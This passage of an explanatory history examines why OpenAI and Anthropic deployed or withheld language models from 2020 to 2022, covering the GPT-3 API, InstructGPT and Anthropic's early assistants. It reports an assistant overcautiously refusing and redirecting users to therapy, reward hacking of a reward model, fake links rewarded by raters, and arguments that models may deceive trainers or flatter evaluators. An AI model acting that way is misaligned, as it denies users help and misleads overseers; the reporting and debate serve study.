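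OpenAI also learned that academic benchmarks were a poor guide to the problems it was seeing. Some covered only a narrow question, such as gender bias about occupations, and others grouped every kind of harm under "toxicity". Some used multiple-choice questions, although customers mostly wanted the model to write. OpenAI built its own classifiers for content such as hate speech and self-harm and used them to filter its models' training text, so experience with one release could change how it made the next model.

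### What OpenAI admitted

OpenAI wrote that it had originally seen GPT-3 as "an internal research artifact rather than a production system", and so had filtered toxic material out of the training data less aggressively than it might have. If OpenAI didn't expect to sell GPT-3 when it began working on it, it can't have built the model as a step in a plan to learn from customers. It must have adopted that purpose between starting work on GPT-3 and announcing the API.

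OpenAI also admitted that it had been slow to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them. The description fits AI Dungeon, though OpenAI didn't include it among its examples. The company's internal studies of social impact had "often raised more questions than answers". It knew that GPT-3 had made some copywriters far more productive and had contributed to some people losing work, but it didn't understand the net effect. It said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year, so outsiders still had to take most of its findings on trust.

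### Whether the lessons were a justification after the fact

A company that has sold access to a model for nearly two years has an obvious interest in concluding that selling access was instructive.

The June 2020 announcement answers part of this objection. OpenAI said then, before it had any lessons to report, that it would learn from real use. Greg Brockman, Mira Murati and Peter Welinder signed the announcement, and none of them was among the eight signatories of the 2022 post. Brockman was a co-founder and the chief technology officer, so the policy staff were not the only people at OpenAI who gave learning as a reason. OpenAI also said in 2020 that it would refine its list of banned uses and broaden access over time, and it did both.

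But OpenAI's question in 2020, "what challenges arise", was so general that almost any experience would help answer it. OpenAI didn't say, for example, that it wanted to know whether length limits reduced misuse. It was also not very well prepared to learn. Six months after the launch it had no content policy, and ten months passed before its monitoring revealed what AI Dungeon's players were doing. If learning about misuse had been the main purpose of the API, OpenAI would probably have built the monitoring first.

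As Adler understood it, people inside OpenAI were arguing in 2020 about how much risk the learning rationale could justify. One side stressed how much the company could learn by deploying GPT-3, while the other held that a release can be irresponsible even if it yields valuable evidence. Several of those who thought OpenAI had moved too soon left to found Anthropic. SuperSummary's *Empire of AI*, a study guide to Karen Hao's 2025 book about OpenAI, also recounts that safety staff worried about the API before its launch, and that OpenAI largely overruled them when they later pressed for tighter controls. Both accounts are second-hand and were written years later. If Adler is right, though, OpenAI didn't invent the learning rationale in 2022 to explain its sales.

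From late 2021, OpenAI's decisions about who could use the API all widened access, which would also bring in more revenue. It ended the waiting list in November 2021. In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval before launching a product, and on 9 November, three weeks before ChatGPT, it stopped requiring them to register their applications. OpenAI could defend each step by pointing to better monitoring, but a company interested only in sales would have taken the same steps. The ban on erotic content is better evidence that OpenAI acted on what it learned, because it refused something many of AI Dungeon's players wanted.

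## InstructGPT and the case for testing alignment methods on customers, 2022

In January 2021, seven months after launching its API, OpenAI added an early version of InstructGPT to it as a trial. It made InstructGPT the API's default model on 27 January 2022. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes this as the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product. OpenAI could now see how an alignment method performed on requests that its researchers hadn't written.

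### How customers' prompts became training data

OpenAI first needed instructions to train on. Users of GPT-3 rarely typed any, since a base model continues text instead of following it. So Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to make up instructions, some of them based on uses people had described when applying to join the API's waiting list. The contractors also wrote good answers, and OpenAI trained the early version of InstructGPT on these demonstrations alone.

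OpenAI then offered this version in the Playground, a web page where customers could type a prompt and see the response. OpenAI repeatedly notified them that it might train on what they typed. Ouyang and colleagues took prompts from the Playground, removed personal details and kept at most 200 per user. About 40 contractors wrote answers to some of the prompts and ranked the models' answers to others, and OpenAI used the results to train the next version.

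| Training step | Prompts | Who wrote the prompts | What the contractors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | about 13,000 | Customers and contractors | A good answer to each prompt |
| Reward model | about 33,000 | Customers and contractors | A ranking of several answers |
| Optimisation | about 31,000 | Customers only | Nothing, because the reward model scored the answers |

Contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, which saved effort because one ranking of nine answers gives 36 comparisons. But the comparisons overlap, because anyone who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, learning the quirks of its examples instead of a general pattern. They solved this by treating all the comparisons from one prompt as a single example.

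Customers supplied most of the questions, but contractors judged the answers. The contractors had to guess what each customer had wanted, and two of them agreed on the better answer only about 73 per cent of the time. They also could not see how the answers were used. Early in the project OpenAI asked them whether answers were potentially harmful, but it dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. Data from customers' finished products might have reduced this speculation, but Ouyang and colleagues used none.

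The customers weren't typical of the public either. For most of the project OpenAI chose them from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, and more than 96 per cent of the data was in English.

### What the training achieved

In 85 per cent of comparisons, contractors preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model, which had 175 billion parameters, to answers from GPT-3. The figure fell to 71 per cent when the researchers included a few examples of following instructions in GPT-3's prompt, so some of the advantage came from GPT-3's need for careful prompting. Contractors preferred even the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences, so the model hadn't merely learned the tastes of the first group.

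InstructGPT also invented facts less often. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the text supplied, it made something up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

The other safety results were weaker. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic responses than GPT-3. Without that instruction it did no better, and when told to be toxic it was much more toxic than GPT-3. It showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

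RLHF also made the model worse at some academic tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax" and worried that developers wouldn't adopt a safety method that made their models less capable. They reduced the tax by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the optimisation step, so that training maximised

r − βd + γp

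The first two terms are the score and drift penalty that Ziegler and colleagues used in 2019, with drift now measured from the model trained on demonstrations. The new term, p, is higher when the model still predicts the original text well, and γ sets its weight. Adding p reversed most of the losses, though GPT-3 still did better on translation and some reading tests. Increasing the drift penalty instead worked less well.

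All this cost little compared with building GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues give the computing costs in petaflop/s-days, where one unit is the work of a computer that performs a thousand trillion operations a second for a day. GPT-3 took 3,640 units and the optimisation of the largest InstructGPT took 60:

60 / 3,640 ≈ 0.016

That is about 1.6 per cent. Training on demonstrations took another 4.9 units, bringing the total to just under 1.8 per cent. These figures exclude the reward model and the contractors' time. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) puts the human feedback at about 20,000 hours, or around 500 hours each if 40 people shared it equally.

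The researchers also compared InstructGPT with versions of GPT-3 trained on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 per cent of the time and to the T0 model 79 per cent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues thought one reason was that academics favour tasks a computer can mark, such as classification and question answering. These made up only about 18 per cent of what customers did with the API, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent. OpenAI could hardly have known these proportions without customers. The comparison favours InstructGPT, though, because the test prompts came from the same source as its training prompts.

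### The failures OpenAI listed

Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating. It replied that there were many theories, including that eating one helps the brain come out of its altered state. When they asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it said there was no way to predict this accurately. It also did worse on instructions with several conditions, such as a request for ten films from the 1930s set in France.

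The researchers noticed these mistakes while using the model themselves, and they suggested explanations for two of them. They had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows, so the contractors probably favoured hedged answers and the reward model learned to favour them too. The socks answer probably arose because few of the tens of thousands of training prompts, most of them from customers, contained a false assumption. As a remedy, the researchers proposed having people deliberately search for the model's mistakes, which a company can do without releasing anything.

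OpenAI considered it a more serious problem that InstructGPT usually did what users told it, even if this could cause harm. During training, OpenAI had asked contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user, and it left for later research the question of when a model should refuse. In the final evaluations, it asked them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness instead, because these were what it really cared about. InstructGPT could also still produce sexual or violent text without being asked, and because it was better at following instructions, it was easier to misuse.

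### The argument for a feedback loop

Ouyang and colleagues described their approach to alignment research as iterative. They were improving the alignment of existing systems instead of thinking abstractly about systems that didn't exist yet. This gave them "a clear empirical feedback loop of what works and what does not", which they considered essential for refining alignment methods. They also thought it forced alignment researchers to keep up with the rest of machine learning.

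The InstructGPT paper acknowledged the disadvantage of not directly facing problems that arise only with superhuman systems, but noted that RLHF is a building block in several proposals for aligning such systems.

RLHF had made the model more helpful than a hundredfold increase in size would have, so the researchers concluded that, for the time being, OpenAI would get more for its money from alignment than from larger models, at least on its customers' tasks. InstructGPT could also often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, although it had seen few examples of either. The researchers considered this important because people can't supervise a model on every task it performs.

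Finally, they said they had "validated alignment techniques from research in the real world". Earlier alignment researchers had mostly worked on theory, small artificial problems or public datasets, whereas OpenAI had paying customers. OpenAI's reasons for releasing GPT-2 in stages and opening the API had concerned misuse and the wider effects of a release. They now went further and claimed that customers could help show whether an alignment method worked.

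But much of the feedback loop doesn't depend on customers. Researchers can create one by experimenting on any existing model, as Ziegler and colleagues did in 2019 when they found that their summariser had learned to copy. In the InstructGPT paper, contractors made all the judgements about which answers were better. The models OpenAI put on the API were updated versions, trained on the same feedback by a slightly different method. The most direct evidence from real use was that customers preferred InstructGPT, but OpenAI published no figures for this. Customers clearly did contribute a realistic set of questions.

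The argument also appeared about a year after the trial began, so it can't establish why OpenAI started it, though it did appear well before ChatGPT. By then OpenAI had a working system for collecting users' prompts and training on them, and had paid contractors for thousands of hours of work. A company that cared only about improving its product might have paid for the same system.

### Whether InstructGPT had a commercial motive

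In March 2022, OpenAI denied that InstructGPT had originally had a commercial motive and said the aim had been progress on long-term alignment problems. The history of the method supports this, since OpenAI researchers were training simulated robots on human feedback in 2017, three years before the company had anything to sell. Ouyang and colleagues also said their purpose was to advance the alignment of general-purpose models, unlike companies that train a model on human data to do well at their own particular task.

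Yet the same documents describe large commercial gains besides developers' preference for the new models. Developers no longer had to fill their prompts with examples of what they wanted, which left more room for other text. OpenAI could also offer a better product that cost far less to run, because the smallest InstructGPT gave better answers than the full GPT-3. In the January launch post, OpenAI wrote that the training "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to reach by prompting. Contractors also had to mark on their forms whether an answer would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

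These gains don't show why OpenAI built InstructGPT. But the word "originally" limits OpenAI's claim, which could be true and still tell us little about why the company made InstructGPT the default.

Customers' wishes can conflict with safety when a request is harmful, and in these cases OpenAI trained InstructGPT to help. That fit OpenAI's commercial interests, but the reason the researchers gave was that the harm a text does depends on how it is used. For example, someone might want toxic text to train a filter that detects it.

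OpenAI acknowledged that safety and profit could conflict. In March 2022 it wrote that more powerful systems would often take longer to evaluate and align, which would mean forgoing immediate opportunities for profit. It added that fully automated copywriting could benefit the people who sell the copy but harm anyone looking for reliable information. It promised to keep investing in safety and policy research even when this reduced the commercial value of its products. InstructGPT could not test that promise, because customers wanted the model anyway.

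### The alignment plan of August 2022

On 24 August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI published its plan for alignment research, written by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, who had all worked on InstructGPT. They called the API "a very useful environment for our alignment research" because it showed how well their methods worked on a wide range of tasks that "our customers are willing to pay money for".

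Here the learning and commercial rationales support each other. If someone pays for a task, people probably want it done, and a researcher who invents test questions can't be sure of that. But payment is weak evidence that the answers are true or safe, since the customer who wanted to advertise a dubious medical product was also willing to pay.

Leike, Schulman and Wu gave one example of learning from customers, some of whom found InstructGPT significantly less creative than the base models. OpenAI hadn't realised this from running it on public benchmarks. This is better evidence for the learning rationale than anything in the InstructGPT paper, because customers had revealed a side effect of RLHF itself.

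OpenAI didn't say how many customers had complained or how it had checked that they were right. Customers could still have noticed something that contractors missed, because a contractor compares a few answers to one prompt and picks the best, while a novelist who asks for a hundred opening lines will soon notice if they all sound alike. Loss of creativity is a fairly harmless failure, and OpenAI might have found it in the laboratory by having people use the model for longer.

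The API was less useful for studying harder problems. Leike, Schulman and Wu wrote that aligning the models on it was much easier than aligning AGI, because people could judge most of the tasks and the models weren't smarter than people. They did not expect RLHF to be sufficient for AGI. The method assumes that people can tell good work from bad, an assumption that will fail on tasks such as reviewing a large codebase, where a person can't find all the flaws. A model might then learn to tell its evaluators what they want to hear instead of the truth.

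They proposed to train other models to help the evaluators. In one experiment, people who read a model's criticisms of its own answers found 50 per cent more flaws in those answers. The researchers hoped eventually to hand almost all the intellectual work of alignment research to AI systems, while people reviewed the results. Ordinary customers could contribute little to testing this, because a customer probably won't find a flaw in code that an expert evaluator has missed, and will be just as pleased with the code as if the flaw weren't there.

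The plan also depends on a continuous view of AI progress. It predicts a "somewhat continuous" transition from current systems to AGI, but warns that if there are major discontinuities, most lessons from models like InstructGPT "might not be directly useful". OpenAI had therefore published both this view and its main weakness before ChatGPT, which is relevant to the company's 2025 account of how its beliefs had changed. The plan also warns that even the least capable models that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use if not properly aligned.

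"Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback" treats OpenAI's existing API as a useful source of evidence. It does not argue that the company should release more powerful models to learn from them. Someone could accept everything it says about the API's value and still think that the next model should not be released.

### Failures that give no warning

The same month, Jacob Hilton, another InstructGPT researcher, tried to explain OpenAI to its critics in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022). In his opinion, the company was deploying models to generate revenue but also to learn, "about safety in particular". He wrote in a personal capacity, but Altman and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had reviewed a draft. The piece is therefore evidence that, before ChatGPT, people inside OpenAI saw learning as well as revenue as a reason to deploy models, and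 that its leaders knew an employee was about to say so in public.

In March 2026 Hilton added a note saying that many of the post's claims were no longer true of OpenAI. He warned that the company and its leaders had "a strong tendency to make misleading statements designed to obscure the truth". The warning is a reason to distrust anything in the post that relied on what executives had told their staff, but it gives less reason to doubt what Hilton knew from his own research there.

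Hilton also mentioned a drawback of releasing models. He thought GPT-3 and the API had drawn much more attention to large language models and created "somewhat of a competitive spirit" around them, which he didn't think OpenAI had predicted. If a release makes other companies hurry, the developer has to weigh what it learns about safety against having less time to use it.

Some readers doubted that InstructGPT was safety research. Hilton counted about 30 people at OpenAI working on alignment, compared with 100 on capabilities. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum where the post appeared, guessed that the safety work really amounted to about ten full-time researchers. He called InstructGPT "almost fully capabilities research", though he agreed that it offered some safety lessons. He said the same of WebGPT, a model that searched the web to answer questions. Hilton, who had led WebGPT,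 replied that he had wanted to explore truthfulness and ways for people to supervise AI. Habryka later conceded that guessing at people's motives was "iffy", and said he was surprised by how many of the people behind WebGPT seemed to care mainly about safety.

The more important dispute was about whether experience with current models can help people foresee the worst failures. Hilton had written that OpenAI's leaders mostly disagreed with their critics about facts. He said they thought advanced AI was more likely to arrive gradually than their critics did, were more optimistic about solving alignment by experimenting on capable models, and worried more about bad actors. He expected them to change their minds if they saw clear enough evidence.

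John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, replied that this was exactly the problem, because the evidence would come too late. He listed several ways AI could go wrong: a measure of success can stop being a good guide once a powerful system optimises for it, a model can behave well in training to deceive the people training it, and abilities can increase suddenly. In all of these cases, he wrote, "things look fine early on, and go wrong later".

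Wentworth also thought that RLHF made this worse by selecting for hidden problems. If people reward whatever looks good to them, training removes only the faults they can see. Leike, Schulman and Wu had expressed a similar worry about models that tell evaluators what they want to hear, but they treated it as a problem to solve with better evaluation, whereas Wentworth accused OpenAI of assuming that problems it couldn't see didn't exist.

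Hilton replied that when he referred to disagreements about facts, he meant disagreements about what will happen, not about what is valuable. He did not mean that only experiments count. OpenAI's leaders would probably give experiments more weight than Wentworth did, but they knew most of his arguments and had come to different conclusions.

Joe Collman, another safety researcher, objected that experiments will reveal only some of the most serious problems in time. However much weight a company gives to experiments, he argued, it will get none that bear on the rest. He worried that a company that likes experiments will end up working only on the problems it can experiment on. Hilton replied that this depends on how narrowly one defines a problem. He said that nobody will see the exact catastrophe in advance, but researchers can already learn something about the general risk from experiments.

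Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, rejected Wentworth's premise. He expected researchers to see real examples of most of these failures before it was too late, except for a sudden jump in abilities. He thought the difficulty would be that nobody knew how to fix them, even with many chances to try.

Habryka thought that building rockets would have been extremely hard if engineers had needed to succeed on the first try. Ngo pointed out that astronauts did land on the Moon on the first attempt, but only after many attempts at similar things, so the question was how similar those earlier attempts were. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, said one could probably build a rocket that "looks like it works", and asked whether anyone would want to ride in it.

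Wentworth's objection applies to closed testing as well as to release. If a model behaves well until it is powerful enough to do serious damage, a laboratory could miss the problem as easily as a million customers could. The objection therefore doesn't show that OpenAI should have done the same experiments in private, but it does show that good behaviour on the API is weak evidence about more capable systems, which is a reason not to build them until someone has better evidence. MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI, later argued similarly in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* that scientists have no duty to run an experiment they expect to kill everyone.

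The InstructGPT results can't show how much later systems will resemble earlier ones. Any reader can see that something is wrong with the answers about socks and pumpkins, and customers who missed GPT-3's creativity could complain. OpenAI had shown that it could find and study such mistakes in a model weaker than its users, but Wentworth was worried about mistakes that a stronger model would have reason to hide.

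## Anthropic's assistants before public release, 2021 to 2022

Anthropic, several of whose founders had led the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI, had no public product until March 2023. Before then, it tested alignment methods on an unreleased assistant, while OpenAI tested similar methods on its customers. In December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT, Anthropic's researchers argued that people who want to make AI safe should build a capable assistant and find out how it goes wrong.

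### The case for a general assistant

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, called an AI system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. They thought few researchers had worked directly on this goal, and that most had studied very specialised systems, tried one technique on a small part of the problem, or speculated. They considered this excusable when there was no capable general-purpose AI to study, but not once large language models were available.

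Askell and colleagues chose to study a general assistant partly because it can fail in many more ways than a program that only summarises. It might, for example, explain a tax form correctly, make up a regulation to support its explanation, and then help the user hide some income. They wrote that researchers might never fully see where alignment was working and where it wasn't unless they trained such assistants and let people probe them "in any way whatsoever".

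The paper doesn't propose a public release, though one would let people do that. Anthropic had contractors ask the model for help with any written task they liked, compare two answers and pick the more helpful and honest one.

The researchers built the first assistant by taking a language model with up to 52 billion parameters and putting 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in front of whatever the user typed. Two of them had written the conversations quickly and hadn't included any in which the assistant refused a dangerous request. The model still often avoided harmful behaviour, apparently because it was imitating the kind of assistant in the conversations. The researchers doubted that imitation would be enough, since a model that copies an honest assistant may still falsely imply that it can do things like book a flight.

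They knew that some of the people most worried about AI expected extremely capable systems to pose a different kind of problem from current ones. They shared the worry, but thought it best to start by aligning the models they had. If that worked, they would try to break the methods and study how they held up in larger models. If they and others kept failing, they would at least learn which problems were hardest, and would have a persuasive argument for putting more resources into alignment and for "more cautious norms around scaling up and deploying models".

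Anthropic had therefore described in advance a result that should make AI companies slow down. It didn't say how many failures, or how many years of them, would count as persistent. The argument also works only if researchers can see the failures, but the ones that worried John Wentworth would stay hidden.

If Askell and colleagues came to believe that they had aligned current models, they expected other researchers to scrutinize the result, and they wanted to know how likely anyone would be to detect failures in more capable models. They also feared that progress on alignment "might be used as an excuse for carelessness", or that people would decide the problem was solved and stop thinking about it. They wrote that whoever deploys an AI system has to take responsibility for it, and that what ultimately matters is whether deployed systems are "actually safe and beneficial in practice".

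The warning applies to Anthropic as much as to anyone. Training an assistant to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions makes it a more attractive product and gives the company a better excuse for selling it.

### Why companies deploy large models

Two months later Anthropic published a paper about deployment. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argued that a developer can calculate fairly precisely how much better a model will get at predicting text with more data and computing power, but not which new abilities it will gain. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of three-digit additions right, while the version with 13 billion got 8 per cent and the one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

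The researchers also tested Anthropic's models on a task they thought no language model should do: predicting, from short descriptions, whether people arrested in a Florida county would reoffend. The largest model was right 63 per cent of the time, close to the 66 per cent achieved by COMPAS, a risk-scoring program. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the model wrongly flagged Black people 2.21 times as often as white people when the descriptions mentioned race. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92.

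Nobody had set out to build a model with this ability, and the researchers discovered it in the laboratory only because they thought to ask. Their other example came from a released product, the fantasy game AI Dungeon, whose players had found that with the right inputs they could use it to generate text on any subject GPT-3 could write about.

Ganguli and colleagues then listed three motives for developing and deploying large models. The first is economic, because a company that can predict roughly how good a model will be can also estimate whether it will be profitable. The second is scientific, because researchers in fields from linguistics to law may need large models and can use them to test new algorithms. The third is prestige, which attracts skilled researchers and helps sell a company's other services.

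The list doesn't include learning about safety from users. That doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic's staff hadn't thought of this reason or didn't believe it, because Ganguli and colleagues called the list non-exhaustive. They were also explaining why companies in general build such models, and may not have thought a reason that only OpenAI gave was worth including.

In the paper, the researchers accepted the premise of the learning rationale. They expected developers to discover some safety problems only after deployment, and said the field was, in a sense, "building the plane as it is taking off". But they listed this among the barriers to deployment, and most of their proposals were ways to find problems earlier or to let outsiders look for them. They wanted developers to do more red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, to discover harms "prior to deployment".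 They said the testers should include people who hold long conversations with the model, and the developer should have a plan for updating it in response to what they find. They also suggested prizes for repeatable ways to break a system, cheap computing for universities, and boards that would give outsiders some say over deployment. They did want someone to monitor what models did after release, but they gave that job to governments.

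Ganguli and colleagues thanked OpenAI's Miles Brundage for comments on their drafts. The two companies' policy researchers evidently knew each other's work. They agreed that release would turn up surprises, but, at least in print, only OpenAI gave this as a reason to release.

### A new model every week

In April 2022, Bai, Jones and colleagues reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that Anthropic had trained an assistant with RLHF and was updating it about once a week, but only for a group of paid workers.

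Anthropic recruited the workers through Mechanical Turk and Upwork, websites for casual and freelance work. Some asked the assistant for help and chose the better of two answers at each turn. Others tried to get it to say something harmful, such as how to rob a bank, and chose the worse answer. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They selected workers for the quality and variety of their writing, and later found that the workers agreed with Anthropic's own staff only about 63 per cent of the time.

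The weekly updates were meant to keep the reward model, which Anthropic calls a preference model, accurate as the assistant improved. With RLHF, the assistant begins to write better answers than any in the reward model's training data. The reward model scores these answers less reliably, at the stage when training depends most on its scores.

So Anthropic trained the best assistant it could and let the workers talk to it, which produced comparisons between better answers. It added these comparisons to the earlier ones, trained new reward models and a new assistant on the whole collection, and gave the new assistant to the workers. It repeated this cycle for about five weeks. RLHF tends to make a model's answers more alike, so the researchers kept several versions in use at once to get more varied data.

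| What the workers talked to | Comparisons for helpfulness | Comparisons from red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| The first assistant, with no RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same assistant, showing only answers that a reward model had picked, usually from 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF assistants, updated weekly | 22,000 | 0 |

To test whether the fresh data had helped, the researchers trained two assistants on about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only comparisons from the first stage, and the other used about 15,000 from each of the three stages. Workers clearly preferred the second assistant, so the improvement didn't come just from more data. Bai and colleagues cautioned that the workers had probably got better at the task over the project, which could explain some of the difference.

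The cycle closely resembles iterative deployment, and the researchers wrote about "re-deploying" their models. But the public had no access to them, and no customers were waiting for the next version.

However, the weekly data included no red-teaming (last row of the table). Anthropic was learning from each new model how to make the next one more helpful, but it was teaching the assistant to avoid harm with data from attacks on earlier, weaker models.

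### Checking one reward model against another

Anthropic used a second reward model to check whether an assistant trained to score well on the first had improved or had only learned to exploit the first model's quirks.

The researchers split the data from the first two stages in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained an assistant to get high scores from one model and used the other to score the same answers. For about the first 150,000 training samples, the two models' scores largely agreed. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that the assistant had begun to exploit that model's quirks. Larger reward models were harder to exploit than smaller ones.

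The usual defence against this is the drift penalty, but Anthropic barely used it. Training maximised

r − 0.001d

and the drift d was typically below 100, so the penalty took less than 0.1 off the score. In the formula that turns scores into predicted preferences, a gap of 0.1 changes the odds from 50 per cent to 52.5 per cent. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be wholly unnecessary. This left the quality of the reward model, and of the comparisons behind it, to do nearly all the work.

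The second reward model could help detect the first one's mistakes without new judgements from people. It couldn't detect mistakes that both models shared, though, and both had learned from the same workers. For instance, the workers often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work, although Anthropic had told them that "lying isn't helpful". Two reward models trained on such choices could both learn to give fake links high scores.

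Workers who rated the weekly assistants thought the assistants improved a great deal during training, but not in line with the reward models' predictions. Anthropic could not have found this mismatch from the reward models alone, but it did not need a public release to find it.

### The assistant that recommended therapy

Earlier in the project, many of the assistants gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. They suggested therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

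The researchers traced this to how they had collected their data. Red-teaming workers had always picked the more harmful answer, because the researchers wanted to see how harmful the model's answers could get. The data therefore contained many examples of what not to say, but little about how to respond well to a bad request. An assistant could get an excellent score for harmlessness by saying "I can't answer that", which is easier to learn than being helpful, so training made the assistant too cautious before it had become very useful.

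The researchers wanted a "hostage negotiator", an assistant that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it. They partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in training, and planned to ask workers to choose the best response.

Training only for helpfulness caused the opposite problem, because it made the assistant much easier to red-team. A reward model trained mainly to judge either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance at judging the other, so the two goals conflicted in the data. The conflict was less severe in larger reward models. Bai and colleagues pointed out that InstructGPT had avoided it because OpenAI hadn't trained it for harmlessness.

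Using paid workers, Anthropic found that its assistant kept telling people to see a therapist, then worked out the cause and changed the training. Customers would probably have reported the same fault, perhaps sooner, but it is hard to see what else a million of them would have added.

### What paid workers could miss

Anthropic also hired professional writers to write high-quality answers, and asked workers to compare them with the assistant's. The workers preferred the assistant's answers slightly more than half the time. The researchers distrusted this result because they considered many of the writers' prompts "softball questions" and didn't think anyone would get much practical value from such conversations. When the researchers tried to trip up the assistant themselves, it wrote that five is greater than seven.

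This is a stronger argument for real users than Anthropic made it out to be at the time. Paid workers have to invent something to ask, whereas someone who needs help already has a problem and will usually find out whether the answer solved it. Anthropic did have a few such users, including a researcher who tried to use the assistant to debug a server. But at one point about 20 workers had produced about 80 per cent of the data, and they can't have brought as wide a variety of problems as a large public would. They also couldn't show how common any kind of misuse was, because Anthropic had asked them to misbehave.

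A release would not have fixed other weaknesses. In one test, the researchers wrote two replies to a question about how American presidential elections work. One admitted ignorance, and the other was fluent but subtly wrong. The reward model scored the wrong one much higher. Bai and colleagues concluded that human feedback stops penalising a model's errors once they become subtle enough, and thought that training for honesty might need other methods. An ordinary user who asks how elections work is no better able than a paid worker to notice a wrong number of electors.

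The researchers also worried that their assistant might be aligned only "on the surface". They had studied its average behaviour rather than its worst, and they expected worst cases to matter more as deployment exposed AI systems to unfamiliar situations, including ones their workers hadn't tried. They planned to study the worst cases further.

Bai and colleagues also objected to learning from customers. A company that trains its models on users' data can cite their privacy as a reason not to share it, and other researchers then can't check its results. They argued that data for alignment should be "kept separate from commercial data" and shared openly. They published their own helpfulness comparisons and promised to publish the red-teaming ones. If they were right, OpenAI's use of customers' prompts to train InstructGPT made it harder for other researchers to learn what OpenAI had learned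 about alignment.

### Holding Claude back

That spring Anthropic trained the first version of Claude, the assistant it now sells, but did not release it. *Core views on AI safety*, which Anthropic published on 8 March 2023, says the company decided to prioritize using Claude for safety research "rather than public deployments". It gives the decision as an example of Anthropic's caution about demonstrating the most advanced capabilities, whose development the company didn't want to speed up.

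Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for TIME, gives a slightly different date. According to the profile, Anthropic had just finished training Claude in the summer of 2022 when Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had to decide whether to release it. The company had about 50 employees, and Amodei knew that Claude could make it rich and famous. He chose to continue testing it internally because he didn't want to set off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later.

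The two dates could refer to different versions, or one of the accounts may be imprecise. Anthropic wrote its own account closer to the events. Either way, Bai and colleagues described a working assistant in April 2022, which is good reason to believe the company had one well before ChatGPT.

Amodei has since put the reason more strongly. In a podcast interview reported by Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), he said "we were worried that it would kick off an arms race", and called the decision "very commercially expensive". NDTV, reporting the same interview, said the decision lost Anthropic its lead in the market. Singh's *Anthropic* reports that by late 2026, when the company was about to go public, its founders were telling investors they were prepared to make the same decision again.

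All these explanations came after ChatGPT, when having held back reflected well on Anthropic. The three research papers don't mention the decision, but they do contain the belief behind it. In February 2022, Ganguli and colleagues noted that a burst of similar models had appeared about a year after GPT-3, and took this as a sign of strong incentives to build and announce such models. They predicted that more companies would build ever-larger models and want to deploy them despite the possible harm. Anthropic had therefore published its concern about companies following one another before it had to decide whether to release Claude, though it didn't publish the decision or the reason for it at the time.

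Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude is also evidence of a safety motive, though imperfect. Amodei could foresee that a release would bring money and attention, but nobody knew how much until ChatGPT became a sensation, so he knowingly gave up less than he now describes. A start-up of 50 people may also have been unable to serve the public. Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected withholding Claude was the right decision but that "it's not totally clear-cut", and a race began even though Anthropic had held Claude back.

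If the decision does show a safety motive, that motive was to avoid a race, not to learn from users. In these accounts, the only loss Amodei mentions from keeping Claude private is money. If he had believed that Anthropic could learn what it needed to know only from public use, keeping Claude private would also have meant losing knowledge about safety.

Anthropic thought it needed advanced models for its research. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* recalled an employee saying that the company wanted to stay near the front in capabilities so that its research would be relevant, but not at the very front, where it would speed up the race. This account is second-hand and dates from after Claude's release, but it fits what Anthropic did in 2022, when it trained a model that it believed was ahead of anything the public could use and studied it in private.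 By Anthropic's account of that year, it chose to use the model for safety research instead of deploying it, whereas OpenAI said it deployed models partly to learn about safety.

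## ChatGPT's launch and the reasons both companies gave afterwards, 2022 to 2024

While Anthropic kept its assistant private, OpenAI released ChatGPT on a public website on 30 November 2022, free of charge. OpenAI said it was doing this "to get users' feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses". It didn't mention revenue, though it had listed funding first among its reasons when it announced its API in June 2020.

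### What the launch post promised

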